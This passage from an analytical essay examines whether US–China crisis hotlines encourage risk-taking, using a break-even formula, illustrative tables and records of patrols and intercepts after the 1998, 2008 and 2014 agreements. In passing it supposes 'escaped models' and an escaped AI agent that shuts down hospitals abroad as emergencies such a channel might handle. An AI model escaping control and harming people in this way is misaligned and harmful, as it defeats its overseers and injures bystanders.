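Nuclear strategists have a similar argument, the stability–instability paradox, which the political scientist Glenn Snyder set out in the 1960s. It holds that two countries that are confident neither will start a nuclear war may feel freer to fight a smaller one. Thomas Schelling, who had helped to propose the Moscow hotline, asked whether strategic stability was "always, usually, or seldom, a good thing", according to NIDS, the research institute of Japan's defence ministry.

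Trager (2024), in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, supports the paradox with a formal model and a new dataset of nuclear-armed states. It finds that conventional war was much less likely when either side had an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons. Earlier statistical work had mostly compared nuclear states with non-nuclear ones, which can't test the idea directly. E-International Relations' *Ignore the Paradox* accepts that the theory has distinguished supporters and careful models, but finds the evidence thin and the theory too vague for a government to work out which smaller conflicts have become safe.

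If Trager is right, protection against the worst outcome can encourage lesser conflicts. But his result doesn't show that a hotline provides enough protection to have that effect. A hotline is a small part of nuclear stability, and missile submarines do far more to remove the incentive to strike first.

### The break-even condition

Suppose a channel averts a share q of the harm from each emergency, but also multiplies the yearly number of emergencies by m. Total expected harm is then m(1 − q) times what it would have been without the channel, which therefore helps only if

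m(1 − q) < 1

If q is the illustrative 5%, a rise in emergencies of just over 5% cancels the channel's benefit. If q is 50%, emergencies would have to double to cancel it. In the running example, where the expected loss is $10 billion a year, a 2% rise in emergencies cuts the channel's saving from $500 million to $310 million. A 10% rise turns the saving into an added loss of $450 million, before counting the premium.

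People who know that a channel is weak have little reason to take more risks because of it. Whether the channel increases harm overall depends on how far people's expectations exceed its real performance. Let b be the share of harm that they believe it would avert, and suppose that emergencies rise by a factor of 1/√(1 − b). For small values of b, each one per cent of harm they expect the channel to prevent adds about half a per cent to the number of emergencies. The formula is only an illustration, and nobody has measured the real response.

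| Harm the channel averts | Harm people expect it to avert | Rise in emergencies | Total harm, compared with no channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 95% |
| 5% | 5% | 3% | 97% |
| 5% | 50% | 41% | 134% |
| 50% | 50% | 41% | 71% |

A channel that averts 5% of the harm is mildly useful if people judge its effect correctly, but it increases the harm by a third if they expect it to avert half. When people judge a channel correctly, it does net harm only if they take enough extra risk to more than offset its protection. Peltzman found that drivers fully offset the protection from car safety rules by taking more risks, but most later researchers found a smaller offset.

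The condition covers only the harm from emergencies, which helps explain why the two governments disagree. Washington values its patrols, so a line that allowed more of them would have a second benefit for Americans. Beijing objects to the patrols even when nothing goes wrong. It could reasonably reject a line that cut the total harm from accidents by a fifth but brought many more American ships.

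The strength of the objection also depends on who causes the emergency. A terrorist planning to release a pathogen won't become bolder because Washington can call Beijing, so m should stay close to 1 for that danger unless AI companies relax their safeguards. The objection applies more strongly to military accidents and escaped models, because the people taking those risks might expect the channel to help them.

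### Patrols and intercepts after 1998, 2008 and 2014

If the agreements encouraged American patrols, the number of patrols should have risen after each agreement. The public record is too limited to test this properly, because the yearly counts that International Crisis Group cites begin in 2015, after all three sets of agreements.

The leaders' link and the MMCA date from 1998, three years before the EP-3 collision. It is hard to blame that accident on risk-taking encouraged by these channels, since Blair had complained about dangerous flying by Chinese pilots before it happened. According to ASPI's *China's air and maritime coercion*, President Bush stopped all military reconnaissance near China after the collision. The pause was temporary, but it shows that an accident could make Washington more cautious even with a leaders' link in place.

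About a year after the 2008 agreement on the Defense Telephone Link, Chinese vessels surrounded an American surveillance ship in the South China Sea and demanded that it leave. Kristen Gunness, then an adviser at the Pentagon, told Fortune that when the Americans called, "It just rang." Officials from the two militaries spoke about 24 hours later. In the six cases since 1999 in which Americans urgently sought a call, including this one, they got a prompt answer once. The new line gave American commanders little reason to take more risks.

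The November 2014 agreement best supports the objection. Its Rules of Behaviour encourage ships and aircraft to keep a safe distance and avoid reckless manoeuvres. In the following years, American activity near China rose sharply.

| American activity | Earlier count | Later count |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom-of-navigation operations in the South China Sea | 1 in 2015 | 10 in 2020, then 5 in 2021 |
| Naval transits of the Taiwan Strait | A record 13 in 2020 | 12 in 2021 |
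| Reconnaissance sorties over the South China Sea | Nearly 1,000 in 2020 | 1,200 in 2021 |

The figures in the first two rows come from press reports and American research, and the sortie figures come from a think tank in Beijing. In a freedom-of-navigation operation, a warship usually sails close to a reef or island to challenge a Chinese claim to the surrounding water.

The rules probably did little to cause the increase. China was putting missiles and radar on artificial islands and expanding its navy, which gave American officials another reason for it. "If we are not operating in their space, we are ceding to their claims," Vic Mercado, a former Pentagon official, told International Crisis Group. The number of freedom-of-navigation operations also halved in 2021 while the rules stayed the same. Experts in both countries agree that the rules do not cover encounters in territorial seas.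 China claims such seas in many of the places where these operations happen, so an American captain could not count on Chinese ships to follow the rules there.

Close encounters happened before and after the 2014 agreement. The cruiser USS Cowpens came within 100 yards of a Chinese ship in December 2013, according to CNAS (2014), and a Chinese fighter dangerously intercepted an American patrol aircraft in August 2014, according to *China’s Foreign Policy Crises after the Cold War*. Another close approach followed in October 2018. The Pentagon counted nearly 300 risky Chinese intercepts in the two years before Woodside, including those of allied aircraft, according to the 315th Airlift Wing. Better rules evidently did not stop Chinese pilots from flying dangerously, but China chooses to make these intercepts, so they are weak evidence of whether the rules made Americans reckless.

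China's suspension of military talks with the United States from August 2022 to late 2023 provides a rough test of whether such talks encourage risk-taking. If American patrols depended on the protection of the talks, they should have fallen off during the suspension. But on 3 June 2023 an American destroyer and a Canadian frigate sailed through the Taiwan Strait together, and a Chinese warship passed so close that analysts quoted in BenarNews' *Beijing seeks ‘dialogue over confrontation,’ defense chief says* called it probably the worst such encounter since 2018. One voyage can't establish a trend, but it does show that Washington was willing to patrol without the talks.

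Between the EP-3 collision in 2001 and International Crisis Group's report in 2022, the two countries had no collision as serious, despite the additional activity. Some experts credit the agreements with making crews more professional. The lack of such a collision is consistent with the agreements making each encounter safer, but better training and luck could also explain it.

### Statistical studies of hotlines

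No statistical study seems to have measured whether hotlines make rivals take more risks, or even whether they prevent wars. *Call me maybe* found "little empirical evidence" of their effectiveness and recommended that philanthropists fund more rigorous work. The closest result is from Dixon (2009), *Third-party techniques for preventing conflict escalation and promoting peaceful settlement*, which studied how outsiders manage international crises and found that the two most effective techniques were mediation and opening or maintaining lines of communication. Unlike a hotline, though, a mediator who carries messages chooses to get involved in a particular crisis and can press both sides to compromise.

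A direct study would be difficult because governments don't install hotlines at random. They often install them after a frightening crisis, and the years that follow would probably have been calmer anyway, which makes hotlines look effective. Comparing pairs of countries has the opposite bias, because the pairs with hotlines tend to be the most dangerous. A researcher with access to full American patrol records could compare months when the military channels were open with months when China had suspended them, accounting for the dispute that caused each suspension.

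### Replies to the objection

One reply is that leaders take no extra risk because of a hotline if they doubt anyone will answer it, and US calls to China have gone unanswered. Kurt Campbell, then a senior White House official, said that the couple of times Washington had used its hotline, it had "just rung in an empty room for hours upon hours", according to the South China Morning Post's *China watches for changes to US’ Taiwan policy after Kurt Campbell’s comments*. David Sedney, who negotiated the military line, recalled that Chinese staff answered test calls and holiday greetings but had to check with their leaders about anything sensitive.

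This is a good defence of the existing lines, but only because they have been so disappointing. It applies less well to the incident channel, because AI companies have no experience of that channel and two presidents announced it, so people could easily expect too much of it. Regular drills with published response times would help correct this. If Beijing took 30 hours to answer a practice alert, no laboratory would plan on getting an answer within an hour.

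Another reply is that those who cause losses still bear them. Even with a working telephone line, Washington would not have wanted the EP-3's crew detained. With q at 5%, a reckless government still faces 95% of the original damage. The reply is weaker for a company whose escaped agent shuts down hospitals in another country, because most of the harm falls on strangers, as it did on the pedestrians in Peltzman's study. Such a company has too little reason to be careful whether or not a channel exists. Making it pay for the damage would address that problem more directly than doing without a channel.

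China could also refuse an effective crisis line to keep American captains nervous. Schelling argued that a country can deter a rival by letting a confrontation carry some risk that neither side fully controls. *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance* applies the idea to conventional forces, modeling countries that may fight over something neither considers worth a deliberate nuclear strike. The tactic works only if the danger is real, so the country using it must accept some chance of the war it wants to avoid. By the break-even condition, refusing a line that would avert half the harm is worthwhile only if the refusal also cuts the number of emergencies by more than half. There is no sign of so large a response in American patrols in 2023.

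Silence can also mislead the other side. Rinaldi's article for the Jamestown Foundation reads an unanswered call as a sign that Beijing sees no immediate danger of escalation, but a frightened caller may draw the opposite conclusion. International Crisis Group describes an unofficial exercise in which American and Chinese experts responded to the loss of an American reconnaissance aircraft over a Chinese live-fire drill. The organisers told only the Chinese team that its forces had shot the aircraft down by accident. The Chinese team assumed the Americans already knew this and left it out of their first call. The Americans thought the Chinese were hiding something and began to wonder whether the shooting had been deliberate. They learned the truth only when they asked directly.
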